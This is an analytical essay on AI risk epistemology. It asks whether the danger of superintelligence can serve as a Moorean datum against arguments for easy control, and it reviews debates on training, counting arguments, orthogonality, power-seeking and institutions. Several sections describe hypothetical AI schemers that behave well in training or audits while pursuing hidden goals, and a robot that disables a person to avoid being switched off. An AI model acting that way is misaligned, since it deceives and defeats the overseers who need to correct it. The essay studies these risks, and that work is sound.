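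Independence is easy to lose without noticing. Suppose someone believes that AI is dangerous because she thinks developers cannot choose a system's goals. An optimist argues that they can. If she replies that the optimist must be wrong because AI is dangerous, she is reasoning in a circle. Rinard states the general principle that beliefs which depend on a claim are irrelevant to whether we should keep it. Her belief in the danger depends on her claim about goals, so she cannot use it to defend that claim. She has to consider the optimist's evidence about goals, and if it convinces her, she should become less sure of the danger too.

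This problem can affect part of a belief. If half of her worry comes from the difficulty of choosing goals and half from competition between companies, she can still use the second half against the optimist. But she first needs to work out how worried she would be if competition were her only reason, which might be 60% rather than 90%.

She also needs to weigh the danger after hearing the argument, because people can be wrong at first about which claims are most certain. Rinard gives the example of the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. It seems obvious that there are more of them than even numbers, and much less obvious that two collections are the same size whenever we can pair off their members with none left over. But we can pair 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6, and so on forever, so by this rule there are just as many even numbers as whole numbers. Rinard thinks that on reflection we should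 keep the complicated rule and give up the obvious claim.

The claim that AI is dangerous could seem wrong on reflection, like the obvious claim about numbers, or it could still seem right. Someone who became 90% sure of it before learning how developers test AI systems should ask how sure she is now that she understands the optimist's premises. In the example above, she was 64% sure, and she should use that figure rather than 90% to decide how far to doubt the premises.

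To defeat an argument for easy control, the premise about danger must be strong enough to contradict it. A 10% risk cannot defeat four premises each held at 95%, although it can count against four held at 99%. A premise can also contradict easy control without predicting disaster. Someone who is 90% sure that humans will keep control of superintelligence only through enormous effort has the same reason to doubt the optimist's premises as someone who is 90% sure that we will lose control. The claim that control will take enormous effort may well be easier to support, since engineers have often made dangerous things safe but have rarely found it easy.

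### The same move against the case for danger

People who find the idea of AI catastrophe absurd can reason in the same way. The usual case for danger also has several premises. One premise in AI Impacts' outline is that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed. Bales and colleagues examine separate claims that AI systems might seek power, that they might get it, and that this could lead to catastrophe.

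Suppose a pessimist turns such claims into a valid argument with four premises, and concludes that catastrophe will happen. A sceptic thinks each premise sounds 95% likely, which would make catastrophe at least 80% likely. But he is 95% sure that it won't happen. He keeps this belief, so he lowers the premises to about 76% on average and concludes that at least one of them is probably false.

The sceptic would find it even easier to reject a longer argument. With ten premises, he could assign each a probability of 90% and still be 95% sure that there would be no catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% already agrees with the sceptic's own, so he has nothing to reject.

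Defenders of common sense treat their beliefs as innocent until proven guilty, and Lycan relays the philosophical sceptic's protest that sceptical hypotheses should get the same treatment. Someone who presumes that AI is dangerous until proven otherwise can expect the same protest from someone who presumes that it is safe.

Someone who is 90% sure of the danger and someone who is 95% sure of safety can both be consistent, so the form of their reasoning alone doesn't show who is right. Neither can answer the other by saying that their own belief is more plausible, as Rinard shows in the dispute between Moore and the sceptic. If "plausible" means what seems most believable after reflection, the sceptic can say that his premises seem more believable to him. If it means what actually deserves belief, each side will say that its own claims do, which only restates the disagreement.

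The sceptic and the worried person can, however, ask each other where their confidence comes from. If the sceptic thinks catastrophe is absurd because machines cannot pursue goals, he cannot use its absurdity to reject the premise that they will. If he points instead to failed predictions of the end of the world, his reason does not depend on whether machines can pursue goals, and the worried person can dispute whether those predictions were similar enough to this one.

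## Arguments that superintelligence will be easy to control, and the replies

Anyone who can say what is wrong with an optimistic argument doesn't need a Moorean shift. Critics have answered the five best-known optimistic arguments, usually by giving reasons to doubt a premise. In a few places, though, their answers will persuade only readers already sure of the danger.

### Inspecting, training and testing AI

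Besides drawing the comparison with raising children, Pope and Belrose claim in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" that training removes hidden plots. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every weight a little in whichever direction improves the network's score. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, they argue that a secret plan to kill people would take up circuitry that could be doing useful work, so gradient descent would dismantle it. They add that human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years, and that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. If all this is right, AI should stay easy to control even when it is extremely capable.

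Their evidence about actual systems came from the language models of 2023, such as GPT-4, and is now historical. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose "flatly" denied that the argument required future AI to be anything like those models. She thought it would hold as long as developers aligned their systems by adjusting the weights directly, rather than relying on rewards and threats or on carefully worded instructions.

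Byrnes doubts that training would always detect an AI's secret plot. A person can keep a secret desire for years without acting on it, and millions of other thoughts don't necessarily overwrite it. He expects the most powerful AI to learn in a more brain-like way, so he sees no guarantee that training would remove its secret desires either.

A similar worry applies to systems trained by gradient descent, which changes whatever affects the score. Suppose a system has an objective its developers would hate, but understands that it is in training and that good behaviour will get it through. It would score as well as a system with good objectives, so gradient descent would have little to correct. Pope and Belrose can reply that plotting puts a system at a disadvantage because it uses up capacity. That is a fair point, but somebody would need to show that the disadvantage is large enough to matter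 in a very capable system, which might have capacity to spare.

Byrnes also thinks the comparison with children gives parents too much credit. In his view, children mostly grow up kind because evolution gave them drives towards compassion and fitting in. He finds the claim that parents shape them into kind adults almost as odd as the claim that parents shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. Nobody knows how to write those drives down, and developers who train a system on people's ratings of its answers are copying adult preferences rather than the drives. Byrnes concludes only that success with children is weak evidence of success with machines, not that AI will be dangerous.

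Soares replied more briefly in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, after skimming the essay. He called having the weights a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having them and understanding what goes on inside. Byrnes illustrates the gap by noting that it could take decades of work to explain why a language model answered "apple" rather than "banana", whereas aeroplane designers could probably soon explain why their plane pitched left in thin air. Soares expected people to understand AI systems eventually. But he thought that humanity had a poor record of getting its first theories right under such severe conditions, and that a failure in this case could kill the people who would otherwise correct the theory.

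Belrose's comment partly answers this. Developers can improve a system by adjusting its weights without understanding them, much as a breeder can produce gentle dogs without knowing genetics. But the comment does not address the worry about the first real test. Pope and Belrose need their methods to keep working on systems more capable than the people training them, and they expect this because they think each generation of systems will help control the next. Another commenter on Byrnes's post asked for an argument for that idea beyond the feeling that gradual improvement should work, and thought an estimate of less than 1% for the chance of it failing was too low.

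The idea would be hardest to defend if AI suddenly became much more capable and stopped sharing human values in the process, a scenario known as the "sharp left turn". Pope has argued separately against this scenario. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, his essay on the subject won a $50,000 first prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, so at least some people worried about AI were willing to fund arguments against their own view.

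The debate has since shifted to how much we can infer from the good behaviour of current models. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* considers several levels of difficulty, including that of the steam engine, where engineers could see what went wrong and fix it, and that of the Apollo programme, which needed an enormous and careful effort. It describes current models as quite well aligned, but argues that this does not rule out the Apollo level and that the problem will probably get harder. On the other side, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares support their prediction with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. Both objections can be right. If evidence from current models cannot refute the pessimists' theory, it also gives little support to the optimists' theory.

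The critics have found a weak premise, that the methods will carry over to superintelligence, and their reasons for doubting it do not assume that superintelligence is dangerous. Byrnes comes closer to assuming this when he discusses the essay's 1% figure. He gives reasons why somebody might build a power-seeking AI even if a safe method existed, and admits that the outcome is very uncertain. He then says that nobody can "think carefully and fairly about this topic" and end up as low as 1%. That statement expresses his confidence but gives no argument to a reader who has thought about it carefully and reached 1%.

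### Counting the possible goals

Many people who worry about AI argue that an AI could have a vast number of goals, that very few of them would be good for humans, and that it will therefore probably end up with a bad one. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* uses a version of this argument. He defines a schemer as a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. A system that wants to do what its trainers reward must have a fairly specific goal, but a schemer could want almost anything. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

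In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion in another case. They describe a network that researchers trained to add four-digit numbers, using just 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible answers, so the number of rules that give the right answers to those 992 problems, and any answers at all to the rest, has more than 430 million digits. If training picked one of these rules at random, the network would get only about one new problem in 20,000 right. But such networks do learn to answer problems they have not seen.

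Networks can fit their training data and still fail on new examples. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that got almost all their training examples right but did about as well as a coin toss on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary training passed close to many of these bad networks and still arrived at a network that scored 98.5% on new examples.

Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments fail because they rely on the principle of indifference, which treats possible outcomes as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any. The principle works for dice because people make dice to land evenly. Elsewhere, its results depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Someone could use it to give any event a 50% chance, since the event either happens or doesn't.

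They also doubt that an AI's goal is a separate part that training could fill with anything, as the argument supposes. They imagine a hospital system that drafts many plans for an operation and picks the one that another program rates least likely to end in a malpractice lawsuit. They would not expect it to start blackmailing the hospital's managers to prevent lawsuits, however many drafts it considered. They think it would more likely find useless plans that fooled the rating program, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate.

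Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less". The failure of the counting argument doesn't justify that figure, because losing one reason to expect scheming isn't a reason to be 99.9% sure it won't happen. They also give separate reasons against scheming, for example that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when their inputs do, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply on noticing that it could escape. But they give these reasons "very briefly" and leave the details for later.

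Several commenters on the essay thought the counting argument could be improved by counting the settings of the weights that produce each rule, rather than the rules themselves. Many more settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so this method correctly predicts that networks will learn to add. But it still leaves a worry about goals. One commenter compares a program that specifies the goal of helpfulness with a shorter one that specifies only "the goal is" and takes the rest from whatever is in the computer's memory. The shorter program is simpler, and it could end up with almost any goal.

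A sceptic of this defence answered with an experiment in which researchers trained a system to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. The system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the system learned to go for the coin, although many stranger rules would have fitted those games equally well. The defenders reply that this system was far too simple to scheme, whereas a highly capable one could behave perfectly in training whatever its goal. This is a good reason not to rely too much on the coin experiment. But the reply assumes a system that already has long-term goals and understands its situation, and Belrose and Pope question whether training would produce one.

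*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, takes a position between the two sides, using an old puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle so that its corners touch the circle, then draw a random straight line from one point on the circle to another. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random distance from the centre along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside the circle. All three calculations are correct, but the question has no answer until someone specifies how to draw the line. The post argues that asking for the chance that a "random" AI has friendly goals is much the same.

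A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction of all possible goals however one counted them, unless one built a preference for them into the counting method. The author answered that hardly any of the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet it is not that hard to set up a selection process that produces clever creatures with legs. We do not know how hard it is to set up a process that produces AI systems that leave us alive. The author thinks counting gives some evidence, but not enough to make anyone confident of doom or of safety.

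The title of Belrose and Pope's essay seems to claim too much, but their critics have not restored the confident argument that the essay attacked. The claim that friendly goals are rare on *any* reasonable way of counting also relies on what its supporters find obvious. The commenter who made it said it "seems obvious" that his opponent had to concede the point.

### Moral truth and two kinds of intelligence

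Some philosophers hope that a superintelligence would work out what is right and then do it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) mentions Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who hoped that moral insight might come from the ability to reason about means to ends. David Hume, by contrast, thought that such reasoning could serve any end. The argument that a superintelligence would therefore be safe needs four premises: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, any such agent that knows them will act on them, and acting on them does not require getting rid of us. If all four are true, a superintelligence would be safe whatever goal its developers gave it.

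In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) criticise the standard argument for existential risk from AI for using "intelligence" in two senses. The argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI would be out of human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. In their view, the first claim is about general intelligence, an ability like ours but greater in nearly every field, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end.

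They expect a superintelligence with general intelligence to be able to reconsider its goals. A person raised to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether this was worth doing, so a mind far more intelligent than ours should be able to do the same. If the superintelligence has only instrumental intelligence, they ask how it would become a threat. A chess program can play brilliantly and know nothing about the world beyond the board, or even what the pieces look like. Cannon also summarised the paper in a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would catch anything the two of them had missed.

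They do not argue that superintelligence would be easy to control. They accept that it would be out of human control if "intelligence" means general intelligence, and they warn that bad design or use of instrumental AI could cause very significant damage.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. By that standard, giving up paperclips would nearly always be a mistake.

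He allows for exceptions. A stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it found unless a paperclip-maximizing AI adopted the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The paperclip maximizer would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) therefore distinguishes two versions of the thesis. The strong version holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence in any environment, while the weak version holds only that each combination is possible in at least some environment.

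Müller and Cannon complain that people let an imaginary Go-playing AI think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but never let it think that killing everybody would be bad. Häggström answers that it could consider both thoughts, but that intelligent agents also reject false statements, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means only "bad for winning at Go" to this AI, then it is false that killing everybody would be bad when doing so would not affect the game.

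Häggström acknowledges that this reply fails if there is a moral truth that does not depend on anyone's goals. He calls the first three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". They are that moral truth exists, that a superintelligence could learn it, and that it would then obey it. He is sceptical of this combination but does not rule it out. He also admits that an answer he gave to the biologist Patrik Lindenfors was somewhat circular. Lindenfors had asked why the paperclip-maker could not rise above its narrow outlook, and Häggström replied that an AI which did so could never have had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that permanent goals of this kind are possible.

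The premise that true morality would spare us is also doubtful. Bostrom considered the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximize pleasure. Human brains produce pleasure very inefficiently, so a superintelligence that did what was right would have reason to turn us into something better at it. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would leave us the Milky Way and maximize pleasure elsewhere.

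This hope offers little reassurance to someone who was only moderately worried to begin with. Suppose she gives each of Häggström's three conditions a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance of all three is then 12.5%. If there is also a one-in-five chance that true morality requires replacing us, the chance of catastrophe by this route is 2.5%. In the other 87.5% of cases, her original estimate of the risk still applies. If that was 10%, these cases add 8.75%, for a total of 11.25%, slightly more than before. Someone who began at 90% would come down to about 81%.

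Häggström names the premises the argument depends on, gives reasons to doubt them, and lowers his estimate of the risk to account for the possibility that they are true. He does not use a Moorean shift. He put the probability of an AI catastrophe within 100 years at around 10%.

### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who fear superintelligence confuse intelligence with motivation. He argued that intelligence helps you find ways to get what you want but does not determine what you want. LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar case in "Don't Fear the Terminator" (*Scientific American*, 2019). They argued that evolution gave animals an instinct to survive, and gave some a drive to dominate. Because AI did not evolve that way, they concluded that intelligence alone would not make a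 machine try to take over.

Pinker's premise is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom uses to argue that superintelligence could be dangerous. If intelligence does not determine an agent's goals, a superintelligence need not want to rule us, but it need not care about us either. Pinker's argument is also hard to combine with the hope about moral truth, because that hope depends on intelligence bringing good goals and his premise is that it brings no goals of its own.

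The usual reply is that a machine could seek power without liking it, because power is useful for almost everything else. AI Impacts' outline of the case for danger includes the claim that most goals give an agent a reason to control everything. In an online exchange with LeCun and Zador in 2019, Russell gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that would disable the person. If the robot chooses whatever makes the coffee most likely to arrive, it will press the button, even though it does not hate anyone or fear being switched off.

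LeCun answered that this robot would have no further reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He had started by arguing that intelligence brings no wish to dominate, but he was now relying on designers to choose the right goals. Byrnes gives several reasons to think that some of them will not. Some people who badly want to win a war or get rich, for example, will decide that the best way to do it is to build an AI that wants it just as badly. Others will think it wrong to make AI systems with no aspirations of their own, or will just want to see what happens.

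Russell's example shows that a harmless goal can give a machine a reason to disable people, but not how often this would happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly argues that the orthogonality thesis shows only that hostile AI is possible, yet people treat hostile AI as likely. Two philosophers have recently used decision theory to work out how much the reasoning about power can establish.

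In "Instrumental Divergence" (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would tend to choose if its basic desires were chosen at random. He finds that it would tend to preserve its present desires and to prefer options that leave less to chance or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that these results are at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

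A building with two exits illustrates the preference for more choices. The left exit leads to one room, and the right exit leads to a corridor with nine. If an agent's liking for each of the ten rooms is random, its favourite will be down the corridor nine times in ten. If control over humanity resembles the corridor, most agents with random goals would favour it. The preference for leaving less to chance can be much weaker. Suppose an agent has three options, two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and its liking for each of the four outcomes is drawn at random from the same bell curve. It will choose the coin toss about 30% of the time, compared with 33% if it had no bias. This preference could discourage an agent from attempting to seize power when the attempt might well fail, because such an attempt leaves a great deal to chance.

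Christian Tarsney reaches a somewhat more worrying conclusion in "Will artificial agents pursue power by default?" (2025). He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it often predicts little, because we cannot always tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. Whether the owner of a port is more powerful than the owner of a television station, for example, depends on whether the aim is to move grain or win an election. This difficulty disappears as power becomes nearly absolute, since someone who can bring about any outcome has at least as much power as anyone else. The claim therefore predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which might include a superintelligence.

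Gallow's use of random desires raises the dispute about counting again. If training gives AI systems goals that are far from random, as Belrose and Pope would expect, we can learn little about those systems from results about random goals. This objection does not apply to Russell's robot, which has one ordinary goal. The reply to Pinker, LeCun and Zador thus points to a real gap in their argument without relying on the danger being obvious. But, as Thorstad argued, filling that gap does not show that AI will probably try to take over.

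### Institutions and slow adoption

"AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish between what a system can do and how much power it has, and think people can limit its power even if it is very capable. Companies and governments already use audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs to control things they do not fully trust. Firms whose products run out of control face legal and market penalties, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge.

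One argument against the paperclip story is that a company would not put a system in charge of anything important until it had done well at less important tasks. On this view, a machine that took instructions literally enough to destroy the world would have failed much sooner, perhaps when someone asked it to order office supplies.

This argument is persuasive about a machine too stupid to understand its instructions, but people worry about one that understands what its owners mean and has a different goal. Like Carlsmith's schemer, it could order office supplies without a mistake for years, and people would give it more power because of that record. Audits help only if auditors can tell such a machine from one that shares its owners' goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think better engineering can deal with deception, but that again depends on whether methods that work on weaker systems will work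 on stronger ones.

Another objection is that although hospitals and banks may be slow to adopt AI, a company that builds a superintelligence can put it to work in its own laboratory the same day. The expectation that AI will spread slowly through the economy rests on a common-sense assumption about the pace of change, and this objection is a reason to doubt that a slow spread would offer much protection. It does not depend on the system being hostile.

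Other critics simply say that a superintelligence would find a way round any audit or law, as humans find ways round anything a gorilla does. That reply relies on the danger being obvious. It may be true of a system vastly more capable than we are, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions can stop a system from getting that much power. Saying that no institution could do so does not yet give them a reason to agree.

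In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI abilities grow explosively. Both sides accepted that alignment is an unsolved problem, and that a very strong general AI deployed in the near future would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism thus depends partly on such a system not arriving soon, which makes their essay a much better argument about the AI of the next few years than about superintelligence.

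### Sorting the arguments

| Argument | What it supports if it is sound | Premise that critics doubt | Do the replies lean on the obviousness of the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can inspect, train and test AI | Easy control | The methods will work on superintelligence, and everyone will use them | Mostly not; Byrnes's remark about 1% comes close |
| Counting goals tells us nothing | The failure of one argument for danger | Every way of counting is as bad as a uniform one | In part |
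| A superintelligence would follow moral truth | Good behaviour, without human control | Moral truth exists, motivates any intelligent agent and favours us | No |
| Intelligence brings no wish to dominate | The failure of one argument for danger | A machine would seek power only if it wanted power for its own sake | No |
| Institutions keep humans in charge | Easy control, while AI remains a normal technology | People can tell which systems to trust before giving them power | Sometimes |

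Only the arguments about developers' tools and about institutions support easy control. If the argument about moral truth succeeded, we would be safe with a superintelligence that ignored our orders whenever they were wrong. The other two arguments remove reasons for expecting disaster. Belrose and Pope should make someone whose fear came entirely from counting goals much less afraid, but they don't show that anybody can control a superintelligence.

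Häggström, Russell and Soares answer their opponents without any Moorean shift. Byrnes does too in nearly all of his reply, and his objections don't depend on his remark about 1%. Among the proponents, Belrose answers Byrnes's objection about language models by restating which premise she needs, and LeCun answers Russell's robot example by appealing to the robot's designers. These are ordinary arguments that either side could lose.

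The two arguments that do support easy control both assume that a system's behaviour while it is weaker than we are, or has little power, is a good guide to its later behaviour. The arguments look stronger together, since firms with good incentives would have a reason to use good tools, but if the shared assumption is false, the developers' tests and the institutions' audits could fail at the same time. A worried reader can doubt the assumption because a capable system might recognise a test, or because nobody has tried these methods on anything smarter than the people using them. If she rejects it because superintelligence is dangerous, she needs a reason to believe in the danger that does not depend on the methods failing.

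## Is the danger a datum or an untested intuition?

Someone who is sure that superintelligence is dangerous might decline to give a reason. Moore gave no argument that he had hands, and his defenders say he didn't need one. But they have also tried to explain which beliefs a person may use as premises without arguing for them, and we can use their explanations to test whether the belief that superintelligence is dangerous is one of them.

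### What Moore's defenders require

In "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision" (2005), the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends Moore by preferring judgements about particular cases to general principles. If a theory of knowledge implies that you do not know your own name, you should keep believing that you do and reject the theory.

Lycan, in *Moore Against the New Skeptics*, instead regards any proof as "an invitation to compare plausibility". His example is J. M. E. McTaggart, who argued that time is unreal. If McTaggart was right, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. But Moore always had breakfast first and remembered doing so that day. McTaggart relied on an abstract premise about what kind of property pastness is, and gave no evidence for it. Lycan thinks nobody could seriously find that premise more plausible than Moore's belief that he had breakfast before lunch.

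The two defences suggest four tests. A datum should be more certain than the premises of the arguments against it, and it should come from a source that is usually right about such things. People who know the subject should mostly agree about it. It should still seem true to someone who has thought hard about the objections.

These tests are generous to anyone who wants to hold the danger fixed, because some philosophers think even Moore's beliefs are less secure than the tests assume. Rinard disputes Kelly's preference for particular cases, and Pickavance (2011) argues in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* that Kelly's criticism of the sceptic fails.

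### Hands and superintelligence

Lycan lists seven marks of a commonsense belief. Such a belief reports something that a person noticed at a particular time and place. It is an instance of a general truth that nearly everyone would accept, for example, that some things happen before others, and it needs no technical ideas. Everyone believes some instances of that general truth, whatever theories they profess. Stating the belief out of the blue would be odd, and denying it would make people worry about your mental health. People also tend to go on believing it even after seeing convincing indirect evidence against it.

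"I have hands" does well on all of these criteria, but "smarter-than-human agents are dangerous" does badly on most of them. It is a general claim about the future, and it has no instances yet because nobody has encountered a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book to persuade people of it, whereas people don't need persuading that they have hands. LeCun disagrees with them, and nobody takes that as a sign of illness. The claim does better at avoiding technical ideas, since a child can understand "something much cleverer than us". It can also be persistent, as Carlsmith's worry about playing with fire was.

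Lycan made his list strict on purpose, and many things we know would fail it. For example, the claim that smoking causes lung cancer is general, and doctors needed years of research to establish it. Even so, the research lets us use the claim to reject a tobacco company's argument that cigarettes are safe, and anyone who uses it this way should be able to say roughly what the research found. If the danger of AI is a datum of this kind, anyone who relies on it should likewise be able to give the evidence.

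Lycan also holds that common sense has to give way to evidence, though not to a philosopher's unsupported assertion. People once found it obvious that the earth was flat and motionless, until explorers and astronomers corrected them. A review of his later book, *On Evidence in Philosophy*, describes a similar view, in which intuition cannot overturn perception, memory or science.

Optimistic arguments about AI are quite different from McTaggart's. Some of their premises are observations, such as that developers can read every weight in a network and repeat a test from the same starting point. A feeling that smarter machines must be dangerous gives no reason to doubt these observations. But the premise that today's methods will work on a superintelligence is a forecast, and this is the premise whose certainty has to be compared with that of the danger.

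The weak reading says that loss of control is a serious possibility and calls for great caution. This is more credible than the premise it is supposed to defeat, because it is hard to see how anyone could be *sure* that a method will work on a kind of system nobody has built. The strong reading says that humans will probably or almost certainly lose control unless they first solve problems that are now unsolved. This is another forecast about the same unbuilt systems, so it is not more credible than the premise from the outset. Deciding which of the two is more likely requires going back to the detailed arguments about training and goals.

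### Powerful strangers

The best defence of treating the danger as a datum is that the machines are new but the situation is familiar. People have long experience of being in the power of someone whose intentions they don't know. A tenant hears that a stranger has bought the building, or a small country learns that a much larger army is gathering at its border. Neither needs a theory to know that they are not safe until they find out what the other side wants. On this view, someone who worries about AI is applying the same knowledge to a new case.

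This is a good answer to the complaint that nobody has met a superintelligence. We often learn about a new case from old ones, and here the old cases are particular experiences of the sort Kelly trusts. The defence, like Ngo's example of the approaching aliens, does not depend on gorillas.

However, we learn from experience to be careful around powerful strangers until we know more about them. Most new landlords do not throw everyone out, and most kinds of snake are harmless. The walker leaves the snake alone because it could kill him, even if he thinks it is probably harmless. That supports the weak reading. The strong reading requires knowing how often powerful strangers turn out to be ruinous, and we get no consistent answer from experience.

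The word "unknown" also raises a difficulty. Optimists argue that training lets developers find out what a system wants, or even choose it. If they are right, the system is more like a dog its owner raised from a puppy than like a stranger, and we can learn little about it from our experience of strangers. A worried person who used that experience to dismiss the optimists' evidence about training would be reasoning in the kind of circle that makes a Moorean shift unsound. She can fairly argue for caution now on the grounds that nobody yet knows the aims of a system that does not exist, but she cannot claim that nobody ever will.

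### Who agrees, and with what

Several recent surveys have asked people about AI catastrophe. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) covers one that the research firm Public First ran for Politico in mid-September 2026, when warnings from current and former Anthropic employees were in the headlines.

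AI Impacts published the largest survey of experts in September 2026. The answers date from December 2024 and come from researchers who had published at six leading venues. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a smaller group, mostly academics. The publication Cybernews ran the newest survey from 1 to 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises it.

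| Survey | Who answered | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2025 | 1,770 US adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, 2025 | The same people | How likely AI is to become so advanced that humans can no longer control it | 63% somewhat or very likely |
| Public First, 2026 | 2,064 US adults | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
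| AI Impacts, 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers | The probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Average 18.2%; 51% of researchers said at least 10% |
| Field, 2025 | 111 AI experts | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Cybernews, 2026 | 103 AI researchers | How plausible it is that self-improving AI will be a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very, 33.3% somewhat |

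The YouGov figures seem to show that most Americans accept something close to the strong reading, though some people may use "somewhat likely" for a chance of one in five. When Public First offered a scale of risks, only 17% chose near-certainty. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the same poll, adds up the top three answers and counts 63% as seeing a real risk. YouGov's figure for loss of control is also 63%, but believing that loss of control is likely is different from believing that there is a moderate risk of destruction.

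None of these questions covered whether people found the danger obvious or whether an argument could change their minds. SmarterArticles remarks on how little the belief seems to affect anyone's behaviour. Most people in the YouGov poll thought AI would probably destroy humanity, yet 85% of those who had used chatbots called them at least somewhat helpful. These answers are consistent, since a person can find today's chatbots useful and fear what comes later. Still, an answer that someone gives to a pollster and then forgets is a much weaker conviction than Moore's belief in his hands, which he relied on whenever he picked up a pencil.

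Questions about policy come closest to testing the call for caution. In the Public First poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Only 17% thought destruction almost certain, so at least 31% of the sample wanted a pause without being that pessimistic. According to Kommersant, this is consistent, because someone who is unsure how likely a catastrophe is can still want safety measures in place first. In the Cybernews survey, almost 40% of researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it.

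The AI Impacts survey is the best evidence on what experts think. About half the researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance. That is considerable support for the weak reading, but nearly everyone would agree with a real commonsense belief. Stronger readings have much less support. Only 26% put the chance at 25% or more, so at most about a quarter can have thought catastrophe more likely than not. This is only a rough guide to how many accept the strong reading, because that reading is conditional on people building superintelligence too early.

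Response bias could also have skewed these numbers. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, and about 10% of the recipients replied. Suppose that only 35% of all the researchers invited would have given a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but that they were twice as likely as the others to answer. The survey would then have found 52%, almost exactly what it did find. The error could also go the other way, since the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. The median answer also rose from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024. People like round numbers, so a small change of opinion can produce a jump like that, but even a small change is unlike our belief that we have hands, which doesn't shift from year to year.

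No single percentage from Field's survey sums up his experts' views. While 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks "are generally overstated", so at least one in five must have agreed with both statements. About half thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, and about a third thought we could always just turn off AI systems that behaved badly. Asked what people most often get wrong about catastrophic risk, one respondent said ruling it out as impossible, and another said thinking that AI would eventually destroy humans.

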